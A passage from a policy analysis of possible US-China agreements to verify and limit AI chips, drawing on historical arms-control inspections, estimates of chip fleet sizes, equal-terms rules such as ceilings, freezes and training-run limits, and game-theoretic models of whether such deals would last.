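- Samples that they took in the United States could not go to a foreign laboratory for analysis.
- If a company refused entry, officials had to obtain a search warrant. For a challenge inspection they would have to show probable cause, the standard for a criminal search.
- If an inspector leaked a company's confidential information and the company lost money, the president had to tell Congress within 30 days of learning of it.

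In 1998 Congress passed a law that carried out the treaty but let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. These limits weakened the treaty, though inspectors still visited commercial plants. Washington had legal grounds to keep them out of a site it really cared about, and other governments could copy its exceptions.

### Biological laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification system. From 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have created one. Countries would have declared some of their laboratories and factories, and inspectors would have made regular "transparency visits" to a selection of them. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that no changes would make it acceptable.

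*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) argued that inspections would not reveal enough about cheats and would expose too much about everyone else. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so relatively few plants make them, and those plants have recognisable equipment. But almost any sizeable biological facility could switch to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Inspectors would see a small sample of such sites, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat.

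Visitors could also infer trade secrets from ordinary details. A factory's capacity would indicate the size of its market and its likely profit, and the layout of its machines might show how it produced more cheaply than its rivals. A company could conceal these details, but a competitor or hostile government could then accuse it of hiding weapons work. Mahley identified no commercial gain for American companies to set against these risks.

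He was just as worried about biodefence, meaning research into protecting against biological attack. The United States had the largest such programme of any country in the talks. If governments had to declare all their biodefence work, an enemy might discover weaknesses in American defences, but if they could leave some out, a cheating government could hide a weapons programme in the work it left out.

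Many specialists disagreed. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the decision a huge mistake based on illogical assessments. At a House hearing two weeks before the rejection, where Mahley also testified (*The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001), former ambassador James Leonard conceded that the protocol was imperfect but said it would improve American security. The talks collapsed after Mahley's speech (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). They might have failed anyway, because some delegations, by Mahley's account, wanted to delete the protection for company secrets and abolish export controls among members.

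### What industry would gain from joining

Chemical companies had something to lose if the United States stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with dozens of members that could take effect without Washington. Chipmakers such as Nvidia would not face the same risk of being left out, because a deal between Washington and Beijing could not take effect without the United States.

A deal would therefore have to offer companies something new. Sales to China are the obvious candidate, and the two governments could copy the chemical treaty by letting only members trade covered chips freely. But Beijing has already been holding back imports of Nvidia's H200, so chipmakers might doubt that a deal would lead to sales. Hyperscalers would gain less than Nvidia from this trade, and they would have to report on their own data centres.

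Johnson's offer suggests a different benefit. The Chip Security Act would require checks on American chips abroad but not at home. A neocloud in Malaysia or Germany could complain, much as Japan did in 1967, that it carries a burden its American competitors avoid. Washington could respond by letting an international body do the same checks at commercial data centres in Virginia. That might help chipmakers keep wary foreign customers, and Washington could do it without China's agreement. These inspections would be a poor test of whether the United States would accept a rival's inspectors, because Johnson made his offer to satisfy allies and asked nothing of Moscow in return.

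### How close inspectors would come to military work

The inspections that Washington accepted did not cover weapons it wanted to keep. The IAEA had no access to work on nuclear weapons, and at weapons plants such as Y-12 in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, it checked only surplus material that Washington had offered for inspection. INF inspectors watched missiles that both sides were destroying. The United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons before the Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

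The biological weapons case shows that giving up a weapon is not always enough for Washington to accept inspection. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but the country still valued its secret defensive research, which the protocol would have covered. Washington's acceptance seems to depend on whether inspectors would come near ongoing military work. All four cases fit this explanation, though four cases cannot prove it and Mahley had other reasons for his decision.

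AI chips look more like biodefence than like any of the cases in which Washington accepted inspection. The American armed forces use the same kinds of chip as commercial customers, and no government plans to give these chips up. Trump's remarks about keeping the lead suggest that he would see computing power as something to protect.

The comparison is less discouraging for the lightest obligations. A deal limited to attestation and rough location at commercial sites would keep China about as far from American military work as civil nuclear safeguards kept the IAEA. But usage reports from a data centre shared with the military would raise the same problem Mahley saw with biodefence, and a cloud company's total usage could reveal as much to competitors as a factory's capacity.

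### Whether exemptions would empty the deal

The bargain survived even though the nuclear exclusion let Washington withhold whatever it liked. Japan and West Germany already knew that the United States had nuclear weapons. They wanted American companies to share the burden of inspection, and a few inspections with a promise of equal treatment partly met that demand.

If the deal capped training runs, China would want evidence that no American developer or agency was exceeding the cap, and it could get none from a site that Washington had excluded without explanation. China would also claim the same exclusion for itself. The American negotiators who wrote the nuclear exclusion would probably not have accepted a similar one from the Soviet Union in the INF Treaty.

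The INF negotiators protected secrets by agreeing in advance on what inspectors could see. Soviet officials had no right to enter the Magna plant, but Washington could not turn them away from the gate. A similar agreement for AI chips would list commercial data centres where inspectors could always count the covered chips and check their identities, but could not see customers' names, data or code. Military sites would stay off the list, so inspections would not reveal what happened there. Both governments would have to decide at the start whether they could accept that gap.

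Negotiators could also adapt the chemical treaty's limits on samples to chips. If inspectors suspected that someone had altered a chip, American officials could insist on examining it in an American laboratory with Chinese experts present. The chip would not leave the country, but the Chinese experts would have to trust the laboratory's equipment or bring their own.

### Whether inspectors could find and count the chips

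Inspectors at Magna could ignore small vehicles because an INF missile wouldn't fit in a car. A single van could carry hundreds of loose H100s, so inspectors at the gate of a chip factory would have to open almost every vehicle or rely on production records and the chips' signed identities. Most American chips are made in Taiwan, so most of these inspections would also have to take place there.

Large data centres are few and easy to find, like the chemical plants in Mahley's comparison, while sites with 100 chips are closer to his biological laboratories. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt a deal that depends on finding every small cluster, but a weaker reason to doubt one that covers only the largest data centres.

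### Getting a deal through the Senate

The Senate did not vote down any of these agreements, but it was sometimes slow to approve them. The INF Treaty took effect less than six months after it was signed. The Senate consented to the chemical convention more than four years after it was signed, and to the Additional Protocol nearly six years after. If a chip deal took that long, owners might already have replaced many of the chips it was meant to cover.

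A treaty would need two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 could block it. That threat can stop an agreement before any vote. Mahley gave the difficulty of winning the Senate's consent as one reason for rejecting the biological protocol. Senators who supported a chip deal would probably ask for conditions like those of 1997, such as a warrant requirement for inspecting unwilling companies and a presidential right to refuse inspectors. Beijing would have to decide whether to accept those conditions or add its own.

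## What equal terms mean when one side has far more chips

The United States and China could make identical promises and still bear very different burdens, because American companies own most of the world's AI chips. Which side a deal favours depends on how it defines equal terms. It could require the same feature on every covered chip, the same limit on each training run, or the same ceiling on each country's total computing power. It could also freeze both countries at their present shares, or give them different duties that negotiators judged equal in value.

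### How large the fleets are

To compare chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" that Koopmanschap and Barten took from Epoch appear to be H100-equivalents, not physical chips. They attribute 1.12 million to China, or 5.5 per cent, which matches the Chinese share of computing power in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The shares change with the method of counting:

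| Method | United States | China | Others and unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| By owner at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips | 78% | 5.5% | 17% |
| By owner at the end of 2025, with smuggled chips added to China | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| By location, for computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% |

In the rows by owner, the American share is the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch traced to named companies. The true share is probably higher, because smaller American companies must own some of the 3.36 million with other or unknown owners. The middle row uses Epoch's estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, and assumes that Epoch had first counted them under other owners. The shares by location come from customs and production records, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises.

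Epoch's summary gives no separate figure for American allies. The 18 per cent outside the United States and China covers every other country, from Japan and Germany to the United Arab Emirates, so the allied share must be smaller.

The American lead is therefore about 14 to 1, 9 to 1 or 7 to 1, depending on the row. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) also gives 9 to 1.

A treaty would need better figures than these. Epoch AI's ownership data cover chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, but not those from smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon. Epoch's *Changelog* (2026) records that an error in the data on Oracle's chips had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, almost as many as Epoch had attributed to China.

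The effect of a ceiling also depends on whether it counts chips or computing power. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of the computing power, according to a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The average chip in China is thus a little over half as powerful as the world average. A ceiling on the number of chips would favour the United States, whose chips are better, while a ceiling on computing power would let China hold more of its weaker chips.

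Peak speed is not a neutral measure either. Epoch AI warns that the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not reflect their real performance, so Beijing could fairly ask to have them counted at less than their rated speed. Memory and the links between chips also affect how well the chips run AI agents. Epoch's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. A ceiling on 8-bit operations would miss much of that growth.

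### A ceiling, a freeze and equal reporting

Suppose one country has 10 million chips and another has 1 million, all of the same type. Three rules that each sound equal would affect them as follows:

| Rule | Country with 10 million | Country with 1 million | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling of 2 million | Gives up 8 million | May add 1 million | 1 to 1, once the smaller country reaches the ceiling |
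| Freeze at present shares | May add ten chips for each one the other adds | May add one chip for each ten the other adds | 10 to 1 |
| Equal reporting | Reports on 10 million | Reports on 1 million | 10 to 1 at first, with no limit on later growth |

The common ceiling strongly favours the smaller country. At the $30,000 per chip used earlier, the larger country would give up hardware worth $240 billion, and the smaller would give up nothing. A higher ceiling of 10 million chips would let the larger country keep all its chips but not add to them, while the smaller could increase its stock tenfold.

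Negotiators could instead apply the ceiling to each company. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly three times the estimate for all of China, including smuggled chips. A limit of 2 million per company would force Google to reduce its holdings but would not affect any Chinese company. It would still leave the United States well ahead, because several American companies could each own 2 million.

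Freezing each side's share of chips at its present level favours the leader, because the follower would have to accept permanently having fewer. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a precedent by allowing Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to the United States or Britain.

The starting date of a freeze would matter a great deal, because waiting would probably raise the share of AI computing power that the United States could lock in. If Beijing accepted a freeze at all, it would want an early date. The United States acquired 78 per cent of the world's new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, above its 72 per cent share since 2022. Google's chip supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than China's estimated total at the end of 2025. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power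 as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

The rules also create different reasons to lie. Under a common ceiling, the country with more chips gains by hiding those it would have to give up. Under a freeze at present shares, both countries gain by exaggerating their holdings at the start, because each chip a country declares raises its share. Inspectors would therefore have to search for undeclared chips under the ceiling and check that declared chips exist under the freeze.

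Equal reporting and a rule that puts the same feature on every covered chip would both preserve the balance of computing power, which suits the country with more chips. But that country would have to equip and report on ten times as many chips as the other, and it would reveal more about its own industry than it learned about the other's.

The smaller country would also object to an accuracy standard set as a percentage. If one country had 10 million chips and the other had 1 million, and inspectors accepted records that accounted for 99 per cent of each fleet, the larger country could hide 100,000 chips and the smaller only 10,000. Equal treatment might therefore mean allowing each country the same number of missing chips, which would require the larger country to keep much more accurate records.

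### The same limit on every training run

A limit on training runs would let both countries keep all their chips. Suppose no run may use more than 10^27 FLOP, and each chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. With *N* chips, a run reaches the limit after

*t* = 10^27 / (4 × 10^14 × *N*) seconds.

A cluster of 100,000 chips would take about 289 days to reach the limit, and a cluster of 1 million about 29 days. If developers wanted to finish within 90 days, the limit would constrain only those who could use more than about 320,000 chips in one run. The country with 10 million chips might have several such developers, while the country with 1 million would have to devote about a third of its chips to a single model. The limit would therefore constrain the country with larger clusters first.

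Real data centres differ by at least as much. Epoch estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If both used their chips equally well, a run that took Colossus 2 three weeks would take Horinger about ten months.

But the larger country would keep most of its other advantages. If both countries used every chip for training runs at the limit, the larger could complete about 126 a year and the smaller about 13. The larger could also run ten times as many copies of a finished model. Parrack argues that computing power increasingly provides speed and manpower, because it lets a country run more AI researchers, experiments and AI workers across the economy. On that view, the United States would give up much less under a run limit than under a common ceiling.

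Parrack also considers the objection that China could pool its computing power while the United States could not. In the example, a government that pooled all 1 million chips could reach the limit in 29 days, faster than an American company with 500,000. Without a limit, the government could keep training and produce a larger model than any single American company of that size. The run limit would remove that advantage, so the United States would also gain something from it.

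The level of the limit affects which countries it constrains. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would constrain both countries immediately, because even 10,000 chips would reach it in about three days. The country with more chips would still lose more, because it has more large clusters that it could no longer use for large runs.

A fixed limit also makes better algorithms more valuable, since developers can no longer improve a model by using more computing power. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some algorithm research as well. Otherwise, a run limit would favour whichever country's developers get more from each operation, and Chinese developers might do well because they have had to manage with fewer chips.

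### Different duties of equal value

Negotiators could trade different duties instead of setting identical rules. The United States might accept a limit on training runs that, for now, affected only American companies. China might in return open all its large data centres to inspectors, while the United States opened a sample of its own. In the naval treaty, Japan accepted fewer battleships, and in return the United States and Britain agreed not to add fortifications at many of their Pacific bases.

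Which side this approach favours depends on how much of one concession is traded for the other. No market shows how many chips a week of inspections is worth, and each government would have reason to exaggerate the value of its own concessions. A fixed trade could also become unfair over time. If China's clusters grew large enough for the run limit to bind them too, Beijing would still be giving something up in return for an American concession that it was now making as well.

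### Older chips without the features

If a rule requires the same features on every covered chip, negotiators must decide whether to exempt chips made before the features existed. An exemption would initially favour the country with more chips. In the example, that country's developers could perform 10^27 FLOP in about three days if they could use its 10 million exempt chips together. Requiring owners to replace the older chips would favour the country with fewer, since replacement would cost $30 billion there at the earlier price, compared with $300 billion in the other country.

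Exempt old chips would provide a shrinking share of each country's computing power as its fleet grew. If the larger country kept all its old chips and its computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, those chips would provide only 15 per cent of its total after two years. If the smaller country's computing power grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, its old chips would still provide 44 per cent. A larger share of the smaller fleet would therefore remain outside the deal, but the larger country would still have ten times as many exempt chips.

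Software could cover some of the older stock, including the H100. Earlier chips such as Nvidia's A100 lack the H100's confidential-computing functions, so the parties would need equipment outside the chip, such as power sensors and the network taps described earlier. Koopmanschap and Barten think such equipment might work for any type of chip, but say whether it could cover every case is an open question. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, they could have the owner switch the chips off and check that they stayed off.

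Aarne and Petrie would also put chips without the features on a register. They worry that someone could legally buy such chips and gradually assemble them into a cluster large enough to train a forbidden model. A register would be useful even if nobody could monitor what each chip was doing, because inspectors could notice too many of these old chips arriving at one site.

### Chips abroad and rented chips

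Suppose a Chinese company rents 100,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia from an American cloud company. Counting by owner would assign them to the United States, by location to Malaysia, and by user to China. Epoch's ownership data assign rented chips to the cloud company. That makes sense for measuring ownership, but it would leave a large gap in a limit on each country's computing power, because chips rented by Chinese companies from American ones would count toward the American limit.

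Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much American computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates that they could be renting anywhere from about 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, but it doesn't estimate actual use. Even the lower bound would raise China's estimated total, including smuggled chips, from 1.8 million to almost 2.5 million. At the upper bound, Chinese companies would be using more than half of American-owned computing power. The new remote-access rule should narrow the range as operators identify their Chinese customers.

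Different obligations would need different counting rules. The country where the chips are located should arrange inspections, since only Malaysia can admit inspectors to a building in Malaysia. A limit on training runs should apply to whoever trains the model, or a developer could avoid it by renting chips from several owners in several countries. That rule would matter for American companies too, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use.

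A ceiling is harder to apply to rented chips. Counting them against the user's country would best reflect what each country can do with them. But Beijing could object that Washington can cut off the rental at any time, whereas China controls the chips it has at home. One compromise would count rented chips against the user's country, and subtract them from the owner's total, only while the contract lasts. Operators would have to report the start and end of every large contract.

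American-owned chips also run Chinese models for customers in other countries. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick 2026) describes this as a way for American infrastructure to help Chinese models spread. This may worry Washington, but it is no reason to add the chips to China's total, because the customers, such as a German company that runs a Chinese model on Amazon's chips, are the ones using them.

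### American chips already in China

Chips in China should count as China's whether Nvidia or Huawei made them, because Chinese companies control them. This rule is fairly simple to apply to legally imported chips, but much harder to apply to smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That range is wider than the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch attributed to China through legal imports and domestic production. Depending on how many were smuggled, China's share of the world total at the end of 2025 was between 7 and 13 per cent.

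If each side's share of chips were frozen at its present level, Beijing would have a reason to declare smuggled chips, since they would raise its allowance. Selling them is legal in China, so owners would not be confessing to a crime there, but they might still fear American sanctions or exposing their suppliers. Washington would probably have to promise not to use the declarations to prosecute anyone, which would anger lawmakers who want to punish smuggling. Under a common ceiling well above China's total, Beijing would gain little by hiding smuggled chips.

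The chips waiting in Hong Kong raise a similar problem with using a single date. Reuters found roughly 600,000 H200s there, which have about the same peak speed as H100s. If Beijing let them in just before a freeze, they would add a third to China's estimated total at the end of 2025. Negotiators would need to decide whether to count chips when a Chinese company buys them, when they cross the border or when someone installs them.

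Many of the smuggled chips are recent enough to produce signed reports. Epoch estimates that about 83 per cent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, and that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. To produce the reports, however, the owners would have to install Nvidia firmware and connect to Nvidia's servers, which they may have avoided for fear that Nvidia would identify the chips. Beijing already suspects Nvidia of hidden controls, so it would more readily accept equipment outside the chips that both governments had designed and inspected. The same equipment could also monitor Huawei chips in the same facility.

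## Which deal would last longer

A deal on AI chips is stable if neither side expects to gain by leaving or cheating while the other complies. An unequal deal may be stable if the weaker state has no better option, while equal terms may still leave both sides tempted to cheat.

### When cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie built a simple model of this choice for their report on flexHEG. In it, two states have agreed to limits that avoid the main dangers of AI and roughly preserve the balance of power. Either can keep the limits or secretly break them. When the other side detects a breach, it abandons the limits too. The two then race until one gains lasting dominance or a catastrophe ruins both.

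Staying in the deal is worth 1 to each state, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. The result then depends on three numbers:

- *W*, the value of winning the race, compared with 1 for staying in;
- *r*, the risk that the race ends in catastrophe;
- *p*, the chance that the first state to break the deal wins, if there is no catastrophe.

The deal is stable if cheating is worth less than staying in:

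*W* × (1 − *r*) × *p* < 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the deal, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. The deal then holds if the first defector's chance of winning is below 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74 per cent. If inspectors detected cheating quickly, the defector would gain little from its head start, and its chance would be close to 50 per cent. Cheating would then be worth about 0.68 times as much as keeping the deal.

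Both inputs are judgements. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might value winning at between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would value it near 1. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. For the risk, they started from a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raised this to 10 per cent because an uncontrolled race should be more dangerous than AI development in general and could cause lesser catastrophes, such as a war between great powers.

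The conclusion is sensitive to these choices. The table gives the highest chance of winning that a defector could have without breaking the deal:

| Value of winning | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 33% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 50% |

If winning is worth 3 and the risk is 10 per cent, the deal holds only if each side's chance of winning is below about 37 per cent. Two equal rivals would each have about a 50 per cent chance even without a head start, so faster detection could not save the deal. President Trump, who expects the winner in AI to win everything and calls the danger a hoax, would presumably put the value of winning high and the risk very low.

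A high enough risk would deter even a state that was certain to win. Setting *p* to 1 in the inequality gives a risk threshold of 1 − 1/*W*, or one in three when winning is worth 1.5. Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1/*W*, which does not follow from their inequality and would imply that a bigger prize makes a deal easier to keep. The error does not affect their figure of 0.74.

### Why the leader might want to be paid

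So far the rivals have been equal. Suppose instead that the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race, with the other inputs unchanged. Racing is then worth

1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08,

slightly more than the deal. The United States would stay out unless it thought the risk of catastrophe was above one in six, or unless China added something to the deal. Aarne and Petrie write that a leader with these odds might still join under plausible assumptions. That is true, but not under the assumptions in their main example.

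The follower could perhaps secure a deal by offering concessions. In this example, China has a 20 per cent chance of winning, so a race is worth only 0.27 to it, while a deal is worth 1. It could give up 0.08 to bring the United States in and still be far better off than in a race. Under a reciprocal deal, China might therefore have to compensate the United States, although most people who discuss compensation assume the reverse. China could accept a freeze that preserved the American lead in chips, open more of its data centres than the United States did, or offer something unrelated to AI, such as better access to its markets.

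The concession would have to last as long as the deal. If the United States received it all at once, it could later leave, and a secret head start might raise its chance of winning from 80 to 90 per cent. Staying in the deal would then have to be worth more than 1.22.

If winning the race is valuable enough, no concession can secure a deal. The two states' chances of winning add up to 100 per cent, so a race is worth *W* × (1 − *r*) to them combined, compared with 2 for a deal. If the race is worth more than 2, the follower cannot compensate the leader without making itself worse off than in a race. At a 10 per cent risk, this happens once winning is worth more than about 2.2. The calculation assumes that the leader gains as much from a concession as the follower loses. If Salib is right that Beijing would refuse a deal that made it permanently second, China might lose far more from a frozen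 lead than Washington would gain.

A large lead can also make a pause easier. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. A pause only slows a state down, so a leader far enough ahead might pause and still win. In the model, a race was most likely when the two sides were nearly equal. Under some conditions, a leader that feared catastrophe would pause while the follower raced to overtake it.

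The two models reach different results because they differ in what the leader gives up by restraining itself. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the leader gives up its chance of dominance by joining a deal, while in Roussel and colleagues' model it keeps much of that chance. A temporary American pause might fit Roussel and colleagues' model, but a permanent, equal ceiling on both countries' computing power would be closer to Aarne and Petrie's. Two of the seven researchers on Roussel's team are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, though readers can check the model's assumptions.

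### What the simple model leaves out

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably prefer defeat by human rivals to destruction by AI. Giving defeat some value makes cheating more attractive, because the state loses less if the gamble fails. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the highest safe chance of winning in the main example would fall from 74 to 68 per cent.

Their states can also only comply or defect, and any detected breach ends the deal. Real governments could refuse a single inspection, run a small forbidden experiment or quietly study how to defeat the hardware. The other side would have to decide whether each act was serious enough to respond to. Aarne and Petrie think a deal could recover from a small breach if the offender temporarily accepted more intrusive inspections, although the discovery of one secret data centre would raise suspicions that there were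 more.

The model also applies only to deals that remove much of the danger. If chips carried attestation and location checks but nobody limited training, the race would continue under the deal. Leaving would then bring little advantage, so the deal might last a long time without making anyone much safer.

#### Whether the other side would really respond

Cheating is unattractive in the model because the victim responds by restarting the race. But a government that expected a race to end in disaster might prefer to do nothing. The economist Li Gan examined this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), using a game between a leader and a follower that have both paused AI development. In one version, a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, so the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a secret advance by the follower. The follower knows this, so no amount of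 monitoring deters it. The leader's threat to restart the race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous.

Fear of catastrophe makes both sides want a deal, but it can also weaken the threat that keeps them complying with it. Governments could reduce this problem by preparing milder responses, such as sanctions, which they would be more willing to use.

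#### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Aarne and Petrie's numbers stay fixed over time, while Gan's change as chips accumulate. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind when both sides stop improving their models but keep adding computing power. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After a year of the pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The visible gap between the models would stay the same, but the leader would have less and less time to detect cheating and respond.

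Less time means that inspectors must find violations faster, which costs more. In the example, the cost exceeds what both sides are willing to pay once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months. This happens about 19 months into the pause. The date depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both sides would keep the deal |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
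| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

Gan calls the inputs illustrative, so the dates do not predict how long a treaty would last. The mechanism is more useful. It suggests that a limit on training runs would become less stable if both countries kept buying chips, and that a ceiling on total computing power would slow this loss of stability. The ceiling is also the obligation that chipmakers and a country with a large lead have the most reason to oppose.

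### Deals that hardware enforces

Aarne and Petrie expect a deal based on verification to be more stable in most cases than one based on automatic enforcement. Automatic enforcement looks more durable because a state could not leave the deal simply by ordering its companies to ignore the rules.

Their reason is that a defector would gain a bigger head start under automatic enforcement. Under verification, both sides keep chips that can do any work. If the United States caught China breaking the rules, American developers could resume unrestricted training at once, and China's chance of winning would stay near 50 per cent. Under automatic enforcement, China might secretly find a way around the restrictions while American chips were still restricted. China could then build a lead while American engineers worked to unlock their own chips. A software flaw that unlocked many chips at once would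 be especially dangerous.

With the inputs from the main example, a country with a 55 per cent chance of winning if it cheated would expect a payoff of 0.74 from cheating and would stay in the deal. If it could exploit its rival's locked chips and win 80 per cent of the time, it would expect 1.08 and would leave. These percentages are illustrative, because nobody can yet measure how long either side would need to disable the restrictions.

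If a verification deal collapsed, the unrestricted chips that allow a fast response would also let both sides rush into training methods they had banned. That could start a more dangerous race than the one the deal had stopped. In the model, this danger makes the deal more stable because both sides have more to fear from its collapse, but a miscalculation by either side could still set off that race.

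The ranking would change if a short burst of forbidden work could bring a decisive advantage. With nearly continuous verification, a side that cheated might have only hours before the other noticed. Writing in April 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find such a fast victory particularly plausible. If it became plausible, hardware that blocked the work from the start would be safer than hardware that only reported it.

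### When only China accepts limits

Aarne and Petrie did not model a one-sided inducement. Its stability would depend on what it required of China. If Huawei's chips only had to prove their identity, China would give up some secrecy but could keep improving its models. If China had to accept a compute cap while American companies continued without one, it would fall further behind each year.

A government that cares about relative power can become less secure even if its own AI capability stays the same. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some fraction of its rival's. If that fraction is one half, China's capability is 10 and America's is 12, then China's security is 10 − 6 = 4. It stays at 4 if both countries stop, but falls to zero if China stops and America advances to 20. To keep China equally satisfied, the American payment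 would have to grow with the American lead.

China's alternative to the deal would also change. The following illustration uses Aarne and Petrie's values of 1.5 for winning and 10 per cent for the risk, but the values of staying in are invented.

| Stage of the deal | Staying in, without payment | China's chance of winning if it leaves | Value of leaving | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 0.50 | 40% | 0.54 | 0.04 |
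| Later, if China can still catch up | 0.20 | 30% | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Later, if catching up is nearly hopeless | 0.20 | 10% | 0.14 | None |

In the middle row, American progress has made the deal less attractive to China but hasn't hurt China's prospects in a race as much. This could happen if Chinese developers could copy American advances. The payment needed is then five times as large as at the start, and Washington might refuse to raise it.

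In the last row, China is so far behind that it would stay in the deal even without payment. Washington could therefore stop paying and lose nothing. Beijing would foresee this and would probably ask for a large upfront payment or a guarantee of later payments. But China could take a large upfront payment and then drop its obligations.

### Promises that neither side can guarantee

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Two states can both prefer a deal to conflict and understand each other perfectly, yet fail to agree because one or both would later have reason to break the deal and no higher authority could stop them. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes three situations in which this can lead to war, all of which have parallels in a deal on chips.

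A large advantage from striking first can undermine a deal. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not help, because the victim of the first betrayal may not survive to punish it. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the same danger arises when the first side to defect is very likely to win.

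Another is a shift in power. A rising state may promise to stay moderate, but everyone knows in advance that it can demand more once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon stresses that it may fear the terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack. Under a one-sided cap on computing, China would be the declining state, at least in AI.

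The last is a concession that makes its recipient more powerful. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because Finnish leaders feared Stalin would use them to demand more. Similarly, if Washington offered China Nvidia chips in exchange, Beijing could use the extra computing power to bargain harder or leave the deal. Offering tariff cuts or access to American markets instead would avoid most of this difficulty.

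Powell (2006) argues that the three situations share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. This gives a general reason to expect a reciprocal deal to last longer than a one-sided one, because if both countries limit the same activity, the deal doesn't make either fall behind. The advantage is smaller when the two countries' chip fleets are unequal, since a common ceiling would gradually let China catch up, making the United States the declining state.

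The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state builds it. If so, a one-sided deal that widened the AI gap between the two countries could raise the risk of war even while both governments kept their promises.

### The case for payment in instalments

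A payment does not have to create a commitment problem on this scale. Fearon notes that territorial concessions lead to war only under restrictive conditions, because states can often trade land in small pieces. The same should be true of anything a government can hand over gradually.

Suppose Washington promised China 500,000 chips in 20 batches of 25,000, and released each batch after inspectors had checked the features on Chinese chips. If China took a batch and then broke its promise, Washington would lose 5 per cent of the total payment, or $750 million at the $30,000 per chip used earlier. China would also risk little, because it would accept limits for only a short time before finding out whether the next batch would arrive.

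Delivering chips in batches also lets a government answer a small breach with a small penalty. If inspectors found some unregistered Ascend chips, Washington could delay one batch until China explained them. In a reciprocal deal, the natural penalty for a breach is to stop complying, and if both sides do that they are back in a race. A government might overlook repeated small violations to avoid that. If a deal based on chip deliveries failed, the two countries could end up roughly where they started, except for the chips already delivered.

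Instalments have two weaknesses. First, China would have nothing more to gain by complying after the last batch, and because it would know this beforehand, it might stop early. Deliveries would therefore have to continue for as long as the obligations did. Chips suit this fairly well because owners need newer ones every few years. Second, a lithography machine is hard to deliver in small pieces.

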